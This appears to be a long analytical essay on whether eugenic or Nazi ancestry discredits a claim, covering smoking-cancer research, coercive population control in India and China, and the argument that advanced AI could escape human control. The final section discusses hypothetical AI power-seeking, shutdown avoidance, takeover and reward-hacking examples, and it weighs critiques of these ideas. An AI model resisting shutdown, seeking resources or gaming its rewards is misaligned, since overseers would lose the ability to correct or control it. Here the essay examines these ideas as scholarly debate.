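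Only 3.5% of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 16% of the healthy men. The patients were also more than six times as likely to be "extremely heavy" smokers, who smoked more than 35 cigarettes a day or the equivalent in cigars or pipe tobacco. Müller concluded that the growth in tobacco use was the most important cause of the rise in lung cancer. That was a bold conclusion to draw from 86 men, especially as he didn't say how many questionnaires he had sent out. He did look for other causes, and noted that 17 of the men had been exposed to lead dust.

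Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger, of the University of Jena, followed Müller's method in 1943 but added a comparison with other cancers. They wrote to the families of 195 people who had died of lung cancer and 555 who had died of other cancers, and to 700 men in Jena aged 53 or 54. They got usable answers about 109 of the lung cancer patients, 3 of whom were non-smokers, and from 270 of the living men, about 16% of whom were non-smokers. People who had died of stomach cancer were no more likely to have smoked than anyone else. If bereaved families tended to exaggerate how much a dead relative had smoked, the families of stomach cancer patients should have done so too.

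A 1994 reanalysis put the probability of getting these results by chance at less than one in ten million, which rules out luck but not bias. Well under half of the 700 healthy men gave usable answers, and Schairer and Schöniger themselves suspected that smokers were less willing to reply, or not fully honest when they did. Either would have made the healthy men seem to smoke less than they did, and so exaggerated the link between smoking and lung cancer.

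The two men worked with Jena's Institute for Tobacco Hazards Research, which opened in 1941 with 100,000 Reichsmarks from Hitler's chancellery. Its director, Karl Astel, was an SS officer who headed Thuringia's Office of Racial Affairs, urged doctors to kill their psychiatric patients and helped organise deportations to the death camps. He called opposition to tobacco a "national socialist duty". Smokers could not work at the institute, and the proposal for founding it called this rule as important as Aryan ancestry. Proctor thinks the 1943 paper would almost certainly not exist if Hitler had not personally intervened against tobacco. SBS's *The Nazis' forgotten anti-smoking campaign* quotes Proctor calling the paper "a political document".

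A debunking argument against the institute's opinion would therefore have been a good one, since Astel would have condemned tobacco whether or not it caused cancer. The data are harder to dismiss. At the conference that celebrated the institute's opening, the president of the Reich Health Office called for research into a possible connection between tobacco and stomach cancer. Two years later Schairer and Schöniger reported that they hadn't found one, which is not what we'd expect from people who were fitting their results to their patrons' wishes. (Later researchers did find that smoking causes some stomach cancer, but the effect is much smaller.)

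It also isn't clear that the idea had Nazi ancestry. Fritz Lickint had pointed out in 1929 that lung cancer patients were mostly smokers. According to Bachinger, McKee and Gilmore, in *Tobacco policies in Nazi Germany*, Lickint was a social democrat whom the Nazis vilified and denied promotion, though he supported their campaigns against smoking. Whether the finding's ancestry looks respectable or appalling therefore depends on whether a historian starts with Lickint or Astel.

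### Why so few people used the German work

Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist who usually gets the credit for establishing the link, told Proctor in 1997 that he had never seen the Jena paper. A 1953 German bibliography on smoking and cancer left it out. Britain's Royal College of Physicians cited neither German study in its 1962 report, although the US Surgeon General cited both in 1964. Proctor notes that the campaign had lost its leaders: Astel killed himself in April 1945, the head of the Nazi health service hanged himself in prison, and the Allies executed the regional party chief who had sponsored the institute. He adds that both the victors and Germans who wanted to forget the recent past found it convenient to believe that British and American scientists had found the link first.

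The Financial Times' *Science in the shadow of the Third Reich* argues that people ignored a sound finding because of its source, and that West Germans died as a result. It quotes Doll's view that interest in the effects of smoking waned there in reaction to the Nazis' policies. But the column also says that no copies of the study reached Britain during the war, so British researchers could not have dismissed it then because of its source. Historians disagree about West Germany too. *Inhaling Democracy* describes one view that the Nazi campaign provoked a direct backlash, and another that it did harm indirectly, by leading Germans to regard health as a private matter and leaving the country with little research in epidemiology. Prejudice against the source probably did some of the harm, but nobody has shown how much.

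Tobacco companies tried to exploit that prejudice. In 1995 Philip Morris ran advertisements in European magazines with a map of Amsterdam that cordoned off an area near the old Jewish quarter as a "smoking section". Proctor replies in *On playing the Nazi card* that the Nazis also excelled at rocketry, which doesn't make the Apollo programme fascist. He discloses that he has testified as an expert for people suing the industry. That gives readers a reason to check his quotations, but it doesn't weaken his argument about rocketry.

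### Doll and Hill find the same thing

*Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* records that Doll and Austin Bradford Hill at first expected tarmac or car fumes to be the main cause. Their politics were very different from Astel's, and Doll had joined the Communist Party as a young man.

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, which Doll and Hill published in the British Medical Journal in 1950, compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who did not have cancer. Each pair was of the same sex and age group, and normally in the same hospital. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the control group. Interviewers who believed they were talking to a lung cancer patient might have pressed harder for a history of smoking, so Doll and Hill also looked at patients whose lung cancer diagnosis later turned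 out to be wrong, and found that their smoking resembled that of the controls.

| Study | Lung cancer patients | Comparison group | Non-smokers among patients | Non-smokers in comparison group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller, 1939 | 86 men | 86 healthy men | 3.5% | 16% | about 5 |
| Schairer and Schöniger, 1943 | 109 | 270 men | about 3% | about 16% | 6 to 7 |
| Doll and Hill, 1950 (men only) | 649 | 649 hospital patients | 0.3% | 4.2% | about 14 |

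The last column gives the odds that a patient smoked divided by the odds that someone in the comparison group did. When a disease is rare, this ratio is close to a smoker's risk divided by a non-smoker's. The individual figures are imprecise, because each depends on two or three non-smoking patients. One more non-smoker among Doll and Hill's men would have cut their ratio from 14 to about 9. But all three studies link smoking to lung cancer, and errors that might explain one result don't easily explain the others. For instance, grieving relatives answered for the German patients, while most of the British patients answered for themselves.

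Doll and Hill concluded only that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor" in lung cancer, a weaker claim than Müller had made from far fewer cases. By the time of the Surgeon General's report in 1964, there was much more evidence. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined odds ratio of 5.4 from 25 case-control studies. In seven cohort studies, which followed smokers and non-smokers over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

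### Fisher's gene

Ronald Fisher invented much of modern statistics, including many of the methods that medical researchers used to study smoking. He was also a committed eugenicist. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* says he supported certain eugenic ideas from an early age, and *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* describes his "lifelong advocacy". In 1933 he took the Galton Chair of Eugenics at University College London. Scholars dispute how far his views were racist. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* argues that the chapters on human civilisation in his best-known book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), are about class, and that he did not advocate white supremacy or Nazism in them.

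In letters and articles in 1957 and 1958, Fisher accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but denied that anyone had shown that smoking caused it. He suggested that the early stages of the disease might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke. He took more seriously the possibility that some people inherit genes that both incline them to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer, in which case giving up cigarettes would not lower their risk of the disease.

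Fisher used data on male twins in Germany to show that heredity influences smoking. Smoking habits differed clearly in 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins, who share their genes, and in 16 of 31 pairs of non-identical twins. He got the figures from Otmar von Verschuer, who had directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics under the Nazis and had been Josef Mengele's mentor. So the case against smoking as a cause of cancer had a eugenic ancestry at least as bad as that of the case for it.

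Fisher's background also gave people reason to be wary of this idea. He had spent his life explaining human differences by heredity, so he might well have proposed a genetic cause whatever the evidence. He smoked a pipe and consulted for the tobacco manufacturers. A reader could reasonably have given his opinion no weight. But a hidden common cause is possible whenever two things are correlated, so somebody would have had to show that it couldn't account for the figures even if Fisher had never mentioned it.

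### Cornfield's answer

The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues did this in 1959. They began with the observation that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose that smoking does nothing and a hidden factor, such as Fisher's gene, explains the whole difference. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have the factor and *q* the share of non-smokers who have it. Let *a* be the risk of lung cancer for people with the factor and *b* the risk for people without it. The ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is then:

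[*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*] / [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*]

If the factor raises the risk and is more common among smokers, this ratio is largest when *b* is zero, meaning that nobody without the factor gets lung cancer. The ratio then equals *p*/*q*. A hidden factor can therefore produce a ninefold difference in risk only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

Suppose 10% of non-smokers and 50% of smokers carry a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20. Even with so large an effect, smokers would have only about 3.6 times the risk of non-smokers. If the gene were the sole cause of lung cancer, they would still have only 5 times the risk. For them to have 9 times the risk, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry the gene. If more than one in nine non-smokers carried it, the ratio could not reach 9 even if every smoker did.

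Fisher's twin data showed that heredity probably has some influence on whether people smoke. They did not show that any gene was close to nine times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers, and they included nothing about lung cancer. In 2008 geneticists found variants on chromosome 15 associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, but each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30%.

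Cornfield's inequality shows how strongly such a factor would have to be associated with smoking, though it doesn't rule one out. Other facts make the factor even less plausible. Lung cancer had risen steeply within a few decades, far too fast for a change in people's genes to explain, and the risk falls in people who give up smoking. Fisher's supporters could answer that people who manage to quit differ genetically from those who don't, but then the gene has to predict quitting as well. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, had already conceded that causation could never be proved mathematically. He thought it enough that there were strong indications against smoking and that another main cause was highly improbable, and he noted that the longer people failed to find one, the less probable it became.

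Somebody in 1959 who discounted whatever eugenicists said would have discounted both Astel and Fisher, and would have been no closer to knowing whether smoking caused lung cancer. Somebody who took a eugenicist's support for a claim as evidence against it would have had evidence against both sides. To learn more, either person would have had to examine Doll and Hill's patients, the cohort studies and Cornfield's arithmetic, which would have been the same if neither Astel nor Fisher had been a eugenicist.

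### What suspicion of the source could still justify

Suspicion was still useful, because in 1943 a reader outside Germany could not inspect the Jena questionnaires and had to trust two men at a Nazi institute to have sorted smokers from non-smokers honestly. She would have been right to want somebody else to repeat the study before she relied on it. When a claim from a tainted source matters and can be tested, the proper response is to have someone who doesn't share the taint gather the evidence again, since discarding the claim would lose whatever truth it contains. Doll and Hill replicated the finding without setting out to, and their result was more convincing because they had expected a different answer.

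A reader who knows the motive behind a study also knows where to look for mistakes. The American Tobacco Company ran two studies that found no extra deaths among smokers. The Surgeon General's committee rejected both for "major defects". The company had compared its own workers, many of whom smoked heavily, with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job. It also had no information on which workers smoked. A reader who knew who had paid for the studies might have found these faults sooner, but the same faults would have been just as damaging in a study by a cancer charity.

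Some objections to tainted research have nothing to do with its accuracy. Surgeons have long admired the Pernkopf atlas of anatomy for its precision, but the bodies in its drawings may include victims of Nazi terror. Someone could refuse to use it for that reason and still think all the drawings are accurate. Schairer and Schöniger sent out questionnaires, so their study raises no such problem, though a person might still not want to honour an institute that Astel ran.

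The smoking dispute was easier to settle than the dispute over AI risk because lung cancer killed people every year and researchers could count the deaths. Doll and Hill later followed more than 30,000 British doctors and recorded which of them died. No one can compare civilisations that built advanced AI with similar ones that didn't. Cornfield's argument starts from an observed ninefold difference, and researchers can't observe a comparable figure for an event that has never happened.

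Part of the case for AI risk rests on experiments on how trained systems behave, which people with no connection to transhumanism can repeat. But repeating them can't check the judgement that turns their results into a probability of catastrophe, so the history of the people making that judgement matters more than Astel's or Fisher's did once researchers had counted the deaths. Delay could also do more harm with AI, because a catastrophe might leave no one to benefit from the answer. A great many smokers died in the twenty-five years between Müller's paper and the Surgeon General's report, but other people were still alive to benefit from its findings.

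## Population control after 1945: a catastrophe warning with eugenic founders

The campaign against overpopulation after the Second World War is a closer parallel to AI safety than the dispute over smoking, whose researchers did not belong to a single movement. The campaign's founders included eugenicists, it warned of a global catastrophe, and it persuaded governments to act. The famines its best-known author predicted did not happen, but some policies that governments adopted in response to such fears did great harm.

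### Eugenics under another name

Frederick Osborn, a wealthy man who had taught himself population science, was secretary of the American Eugenics Society in 1937. *Eliminating the Inferior* records that he called Germany's sterilisation programme "apparently an excellent one" that year. He later became more cautious. Time's *Eugenics for Democracy* reported that he opposed compulsory sterilisation for all but a limited group of people and thought genetic tools were dangerous in a dictator's hands.

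*Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden 2006) describes how Osborn then rebuilt the movement. Osborn accused the early eugenicists of dressing up class prejudice as science, and he and his supporters stopped using words like "degeneracy". But they still assumed that people who did well in society tended to have better genes. Surveys showed that less successful people wanted contraception. On that assumption, giving it to them would improve the nation's heredity without anyone needing to mention eugenics. In *The future of human heredity* (1968), Osborn wrote that eugenic goals were most likely to be reached under a name other than eugenics.

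John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council in 1952, which became the leading American organisation for population research. Osborn was its vice-president until 1957 and then president until 1959. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group hostile to population control, quotes the Council's early view that modern civilisation had weakened natural selection "by saving more 'weak' lives and enabling them to reproduce".

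Population control's descent from eugenics is well documented, far better than effective altruism's, but it is harder to say how much of the old programme survived. Science for the People's *The Work of Raymond Pearl* argues that population control was eugenics in a new form, with the wealthy still trying to control how many children the poor had. But a review of the historian Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* in The New York Review of Books points out that eugenicists at first opposed wider access to birth control, because they expected white middle-class women to use it most. Ramsden finds that the Council gave the number of births much higher priority than their genetic "quality", and that Osborn obtained only limited funds for medical genetics. Some scientists wanted to do more about quality. The geneticist Hermann Muller hoped that people who had accepted limits on quantity would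 find it a short step to planning for quality. The ecologist Garrett Hardin wrote in 1968 that the freedom to breed was "intolerable", and that biologically fitter people should legally inherit more.

### Ehrlich's argument and what happened to it

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, brought the warning to a mass audience. *The Population Bomb* sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared over 20 times on NBC's *Tonight Show*, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. The factual argument that Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, put forward has five premises:

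1. A population grows as long as births outnumber deaths, and it grows like money at compound interest. With 30 births and 10 deaths a year per 1,000 people, it grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years (70 divided by the percentage). The world's population was doubling every 37 years, and many poor countries' populations every 20 to 35.
2. Rapid growth would continue, because about 40% of people in poor countries were under 15 and would soon have children of their own.
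3. Food production in poor countries had been falling behind population since about 1958. In 1966 the world gained some 70 million people without a matching increase in food, which left 2% less for each person.
4. Neither better farming nor imports could close the gap in time. Only ten countries grew more food than they consumed, and the United States, which supplied over half of the surplus, was already sending India a quarter of its wheat crop.
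5. Growth could end only through fewer births or more deaths, and births would not fall soon enough.

Ehrlich concluded that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did.

The first two premises were largely right and the third was a fair reading of some very bad harvests, but the fourth was wrong. Ehrlich called the new varieties of wheat and rice hopeful signs but thought it was too early to judge them. The historian Mytheli Sreenivas reports in *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* that within five years India's wheat harvest had grown by 150% and its rice harvest by more than 30%. Ehrlich had quoted an expert who gave odds of two to one that India's grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. In 1970–71 it was about 108 million tonnes. Another expert he quoted could not see how India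 would feed 200 million more people by 1980. India gained nearly that many and had no famine on the scale Ehrlich feared. Many Indians still went hungry, because larger harvests did little for people with no land and no money.

Ehrlich estimated that at least 3.5 million people starved to death in 1968. At that rate, 35 million would die in ten years, so the average annual toll would have had to be nearly six times as high to reach even 200 million in a decade. Instead, famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, mostly in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, and the world's death rate fell.

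Birth rates also fell, from a worldwide average of about five children per woman in the late 1960s to fewer than four by 1980 and about 2.3 today. The decline came too late to explain why there was no mass starvation in the early 1970s, but it disproved the longer-term forecast that only famine, war or disease would slow population growth. In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich extended his deadline, predicting that hundreds of millions would starve "in the 1970s and 1980s". Forty years after the book came out, Paul and Anne Ehrlich still thought it useful "despite its flaws".

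People could see that the forecast had failed without knowing about Osborn. His history was also a poor guide to Ehrlich's views, since Ramsden notes that Ehrlich criticised the theory of genetic degeneration. Ehrlich does joke, though, that colonising the stars would mean sending away responsible people and leaving the irresponsible behind to breed, which sounds a lot like the old worry about degeneration. The Rockefeller Foundation had also paid for much of the plant breeding behind the new wheat, so someone who distrusted everything the Rockefellers funded would have distrusted both the warning about famine and the seeds that helped to prevent it. Someone who ignored all warnings from movements with eugenic founders would have been right about famine, but only by luck, since they would also have dismissed the evidence from Jena that smoking causes lung cancer.

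### India's sterilisation campaign

Ehrlich's policy did not follow from his forecast. He wanted the United States to control its own population through incentives and penalties, or "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and to use its power to push other countries into programmes of their own. Someone could have believed his forecast of famine and still rejected compulsion. A government could also abandon the forecast and still use compulsion, roughly as India did. The harshest measures there came just as the new crops were making their greatest gains. By then, Rebecca Williams argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), the government saw family planning mainly as a technical fix for poverty.

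India's government had supported family planning since 1952, and in the 1960s it began to set numerical targets and pay people to meet them. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended parliamentary democracy. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, became the unofficial leader of the family planning campaign. According to official figures given by Sreenivas, doctors sterilised 2.6 million people in 1975–76 and 8.2 million in 1976–77, compared with 1.8 million in 1967–68. About three-quarters of the operations in 1976–77 were vasectomies.

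Some people were sterilised by outright force, but much of the pressure came through paperwork. State employees had quotas, which they could meet by having the operation themselves or by producing certificates showing that they had "motivated" somebody else. One Delhi schoolteacher told pupils that they would fail their exams unless their parents handed over certificates. Housing officials demanded certificates from families whose homes the government had just demolished. Econlib (2008) quotes Connelly's list of things that people could get only if they were sterilised, including irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, rickshaw licences and medical care.

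Middlemen soon began to trade in certificates, so people could comply without being sterilised themselves if they had the money to buy one. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo, whose research in Delhi Sreenivas draws on, found that the pressure applied to everyone in theory but in practice "accumulated downwards", towards slum dwellers and the landless poor. The earlier vasectomy camps had drawn on much the same people, paying between 70 and 150 rupees when most of the men who came earned less than 100 a month.

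Foreign funders had helped to build this system. The Ford Foundation had supported Indian family planning since the 1950s, and Prakash's *The Emergency Package* cites a Population Council employee's remark that the Indian government did whatever Ford said. In the mid-1960s the Council supplied a million intrauterine devices, which arrived unsterilised and with one inserter for every twenty devices. The United States tied food aid to commitments on population control. Consultants from Ford, the United Nations and the World Bank recommended the incentive payments. According to a summary of Connelly's *Population Control in India*, UN and World Bank consultants fully supported the coercive policies. The New York Sun's *Birth Control*, a review of Connelly's book, adds that the Bank pressed India to sterilise many more people and that its president, Robert McNamara, in effect encouraged the campaign.

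Indian politicians ran the Emergency's sterilisation campaign, though, so it would be wrong to treat it as a foreign project. Sreenivas notes that foreign money never exceeded 10% of India's health budget, and that Indian elites had long had their own fears about births among poor, lower-caste and Muslim families. After voters removed the government in March 1977, the country continued sterilisation but mostly stopped operating on men. Women made up more than 80% of those sterilised in 1977–78.

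### What an observer could have predicted in 1965

Someone in 1965 who knew about Osborn's career, but not what would happen in India, might reasonably have guessed that if the programme became coercive, it would coerce the poor. Osborn had said for years that he wanted the less successful to have fewer children, and people could use his methods without saying why. This is the best case for paying attention to ancestry. When a movement's leader has recommended working towards eugenic goals without naming them, the absence of eugenic language from its later documents is not very reassuring. But this reasoning requires a record of that advice, which exists for Osborn. Without one, a critic could treat any movement's silence as proof of a hidden aim, and nothing the movement published could clear it.

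A second observer, who had never heard of Osborn, could have made a better prediction by reading what population controllers told each other. Sreenivas describes a conference on the IUD that the Population Council held in New York in 1962. One doctor there suggested that the individual patient might be "expendable in the general scheme of things", above all when an infection left her sterile but did not kill her. Alan Guttmacher, a leading figure in Planned Parenthood, wanted fewer restrictions on who could have the device in "underdeveloped countries". He also favoured inserting it soon after childbirth, and explained that he meant clinic patients rather than the "carriage trade", people who could afford private doctors. In Madras, officials were already paying 30 rupees to each person who agreed to sterilisation and 10 to whoever brought them in. A former census commissioner there had argued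 that the mass of the people needed surgery, while people who could be "largely left to themselves" could use other contraceptives.

The second observer would have known which safeguards doctors were prepared to drop, for which patients, and how the payments worked. The first would have had only a general suspicion, which could have misled her, because birth control in rich countries also had eugenicists in its past, yet millions of women there chose the pill and were glad to have it. Guttmacher had the same intellectual ancestors whichever patients he was discussing, but the patients differed in whether they could refuse, complain or go to another doctor. His conference concerned women, but most of the people India sterilised during the Emergency were men, which neither observer was likely to foresee.

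### The one-child policy

If eugenic ancestry explains who suffers from population control, coercive programmes with other origins should harm different people. China's one-child policy is one test. The University of Chicago's summary of *Fatal Misconception* presents it, along with India's sterilisation camps, as the culmination of a single global movement. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces it more specifically to Song Jian, an engineer who worked on missile guidance. Song learned at a 1978 conference in Helsinki of European attempts to apply control theory to population. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. Song treated the birth rate as the setting to adjust and the future size of the population as the target. He calculated that at mid-1970s fertility rates China would have more than four billion people by 2080, and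 that the ideal number was around 700 million. By his equations, which left out the effects on families, only a rapid move to one child per couple would bring the total anywhere near that.

Other scholars think Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit, since officials were already promoting one-child families before he published his results. China is also not a fully independent test, because the European work had grown out of the same Western alarm about population and resources. Chinese policy had a eugenic strand too. Officials called for "fewer and better births", and a 1994 law required couples with certain serious hereditary conditions to agree to long-term contraception or sterilisation before they could marry. But eugenics doesn't explain the one-child rule itself, which was strictest for the educated, urban Han Chinese whom a eugenicist would have wanted to have more children. Many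 rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, and the rules for ethnic minorities were often looser still.

The burden nevertheless fell heavily on people with little power. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors carried out about 20 million sterilisations, roughly four-fifths of them on women, and officials forced many women to have abortions. Much of the worst coercion took place in the countryside, where families wanted more children than the rules allowed. So a programme can do this kind of harm without a eugenic founder if local officials have targets to meet and people can't refuse.

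### Auditing the targets

This supports a narrow lesson, that eugenic ancestry is a reason to check a programme's targets and burdens early and to be less easily reassured by mild language. The check itself has to be based on the programme's own rules. An auditor in India would have asked what officials were counting, what happened to a clerk who missed his quota, and whether a landless labourer could refuse without losing his ration card. She should ask the same questions about a programme whose founders had no ties to eugenics.

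The answers are mostly different for AI safety. Its typical proposals would make developers test their systems, report accidents or stop training models above a certain size. These rules would mainly put pressure on executives and shareholders of very rich companies, who can hire lawyers and lobby against them. None of the proposals gives officials a quota of poor people to sterilize. Some could still harm other people. A long pause might delay medicines that sick people need, limits on chip sales could shut poorer countries out of the technology, and a strict enough ban might require governments to monitor what people do with their own computers. An auditor should examine that kind of monitoring most closely, because it would constrain people who can't easily refuse.

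People who believe they are preventing a catastrophe can excuse great harm to others, and the more lives they think are at stake, the more harm they can excuse. In the mid-1960s, India's health minister, Sushila Nayar, told scientists and family planners that in a programme on a war footing "an occasional casualty should not scare you away". AI safety shares this risk with population control, and the risk has nothing to do with Galton's eugenics. Many people in AI safety think everyone's life is at stake, so the temptation to excuse harm could be stronger for them than it was for Nayar.

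## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

Ehrlich's forecast of famine failed because one of its premises was false, and people learned this from harvest figures, not from Osborn's career. The warning about AI has premises too, and readers can examine them in the same way. A short version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are highly capable and goal-directed, meaning that they carry out long plans to bring about some result. This is a forecast about engineering and commerce. It doesn't depend on heredity, human enhancement or a posthuman future, although it does assume that machines can have something like general intelligence, a concept with a history of its own.
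2. Training will not reliably give these systems the goals that their developers intended. This is a claim about machine learning, and no fact about human heredity, enhancement or posthumans bears on it.
3. Systems with many different goals will find it useful to have more resources and to keep running, so some will try to secure both. This is a claim about means and ends. It would hold for a system whose only goal was to run a bottling plant, so it needs no premise about heredity, better humans or posthumans either.
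4. A system that tried this with enough access to computers, money and infrastructure could take control from people in a way they could never reverse. This is a claim about security and institutions, and it concerns human beings as they are now.

The conclusion is that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI. Estimating how likely this is takes further judgement. How bad the loss would be depends partly on how much weight someone gives to future people.

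Some evidence suggests that people who argue about this disagree mainly over such premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a technology interview show. They found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk, and the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

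Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of the field, though, and critics could use another finding from the same study. Across all topics, speakers left about 42% of their value premises unstated, compared with roughly 9% of their factual premises. Longino's point about shared assumptions may explain the difference.

### Warnings from before the Extropians

The premises are older than the movements that Gebru and Torres criticise. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) gives a timeline of early warnings. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote as lukeprog, then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, so the timeline is the movement's own account of its ancestors. It begins in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted that machines would make humans "the inferior race" and recommended destroying every machine. Butler was adapting Darwin, and his talk of inferior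 races sounds a lot like Galton. But he published six years before Galton's *Hereditary Genius*, and the later arguments don't depend on that vocabulary.

Alan Turing raised the subject twice in 1951. In one talk, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he supposed that people might keep control of thinking machines by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that we should still "feel greatly humbled". In the other, he expected machines to overtake us quickly once they could think, and said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He didn't explain how this would happen or predict extinction.

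In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained in more detail how machines could escape human control. He observed that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, draughts programs could beat the people who wrote them, and concluded that a machine can produce more than people put into it. He worried that a machine may finish acting before anyone understands what it is doing. He also worried that if a military machine learned from war games whose scoring didn't match what a country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival. He therefore argued that people had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His point about purpose is close to the second premise, and his point about speed supports the fourth.

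The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect very capable machines. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet the abstract of his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the statement that human survival depends on building one soon. In 1970 he added much of the third premise, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces. He wrote that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

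The main parts of the argument existed by 1970, some twenty years before the Extropians had an email list. Turing, Wiener and Good were not independent sources, since Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. But they gave different reasons. Turing relied on how quickly machines would learn, Wiener on mismatched purposes and slow human reactions, and Good on machines designing machines. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than if they had only copied the argument, though all three were speculating about machines that nobody had built.

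Good is not independent of the later movement either, since it took the idea of an intelligence explosion from him. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea through the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to Bostrom. They argue that confidence in transformative AI rests largely on assumptions about history that technical expertise can't settle, such as that technological progress keeps accelerating and that competitors will do anything to be first. Their argument counts mainly against the first premise, and particularly against anyone who treats it as inevitable. The argument has less force once developers have built systems that carry out long tasks.

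The best-known recent proponents of this argument are Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks. Russell imagines people telling a system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours to test drugs. This is a new example of Wiener's worry about purposes. A critic who suspects shared reading and shared funding is right that both exist. Russell endorsed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, helped fund his research centre and has also funded Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero.

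Hinton and Bengio had spent decades building the technology before they raised the alarm in 2023, and both said that the progress of language models had changed their minds. People who would have raised the alarm whatever the evidence don't usually wait that long. Their background did not determine their views either, because LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and once worked in Hinton's laboratory, disagrees. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and describes himself as "mildly depressed". If he is right, both groups' forecasts deserve less trust, but for a reason unrelated to eugenics.

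### Attacking a premise

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) challenges the third premise on its merits. David Thorstad is a philosopher and a critic of longtermism, but his paper quotes Bostrom only to state a thesis precisely and then criticize it.

Bostrom argues that resources and survival would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents that do seek power may also want only a little. The argument therefore depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue things like resources and survival so far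 that success would permanently disempower humanity.

One argument for this stronger claim is that training goes wrong. Researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad grants that errors like these will continue. But some misaligned systems, such as one that slightly overvalued green tea, would be nothing to fear. He thinks catastrophic errors are much less likely in systems that learn from nearly all human writing. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

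The other support is a mathematical proof. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of decision problems, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for ever or stay on and settle in whichever of four other states it likes best. If five different rewards are assigned to the five states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward one time in five, so a patient agent will stay on in the other four-fifths of cases.

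Thorstad's most effective objection is that agents don't get their values at random. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Someone could swap the values he assigns to these acts on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Listing more crimes he could commit increases the number of possible bad value functions without making him more dangerous. Training is imperfect, but it selects for some values over others, and the theorem doesn't account for this.

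Thorstad also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 96 states, the world outside still has four, and values are assigned at random, the state the agent values most will be in Dreamland 96 times in 100. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. Either engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. Thorstad sympathises with the second conclusion, which also defeats the original argument. He adds that the theorem defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense.

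Defenders have several answers. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to account for training in the mathematics, and proved that a trained agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation if its goal could be any of those consistent with its training rewards. This narrows the set of possible goals, but the proof still relies on how many of them favour each choice, so Thorstad's objection about selection still applies. A better answer is that a chatbot's statement about tumours is evidence that it knows what people want, but the danger depends on whether an AI acts on that knowledge.

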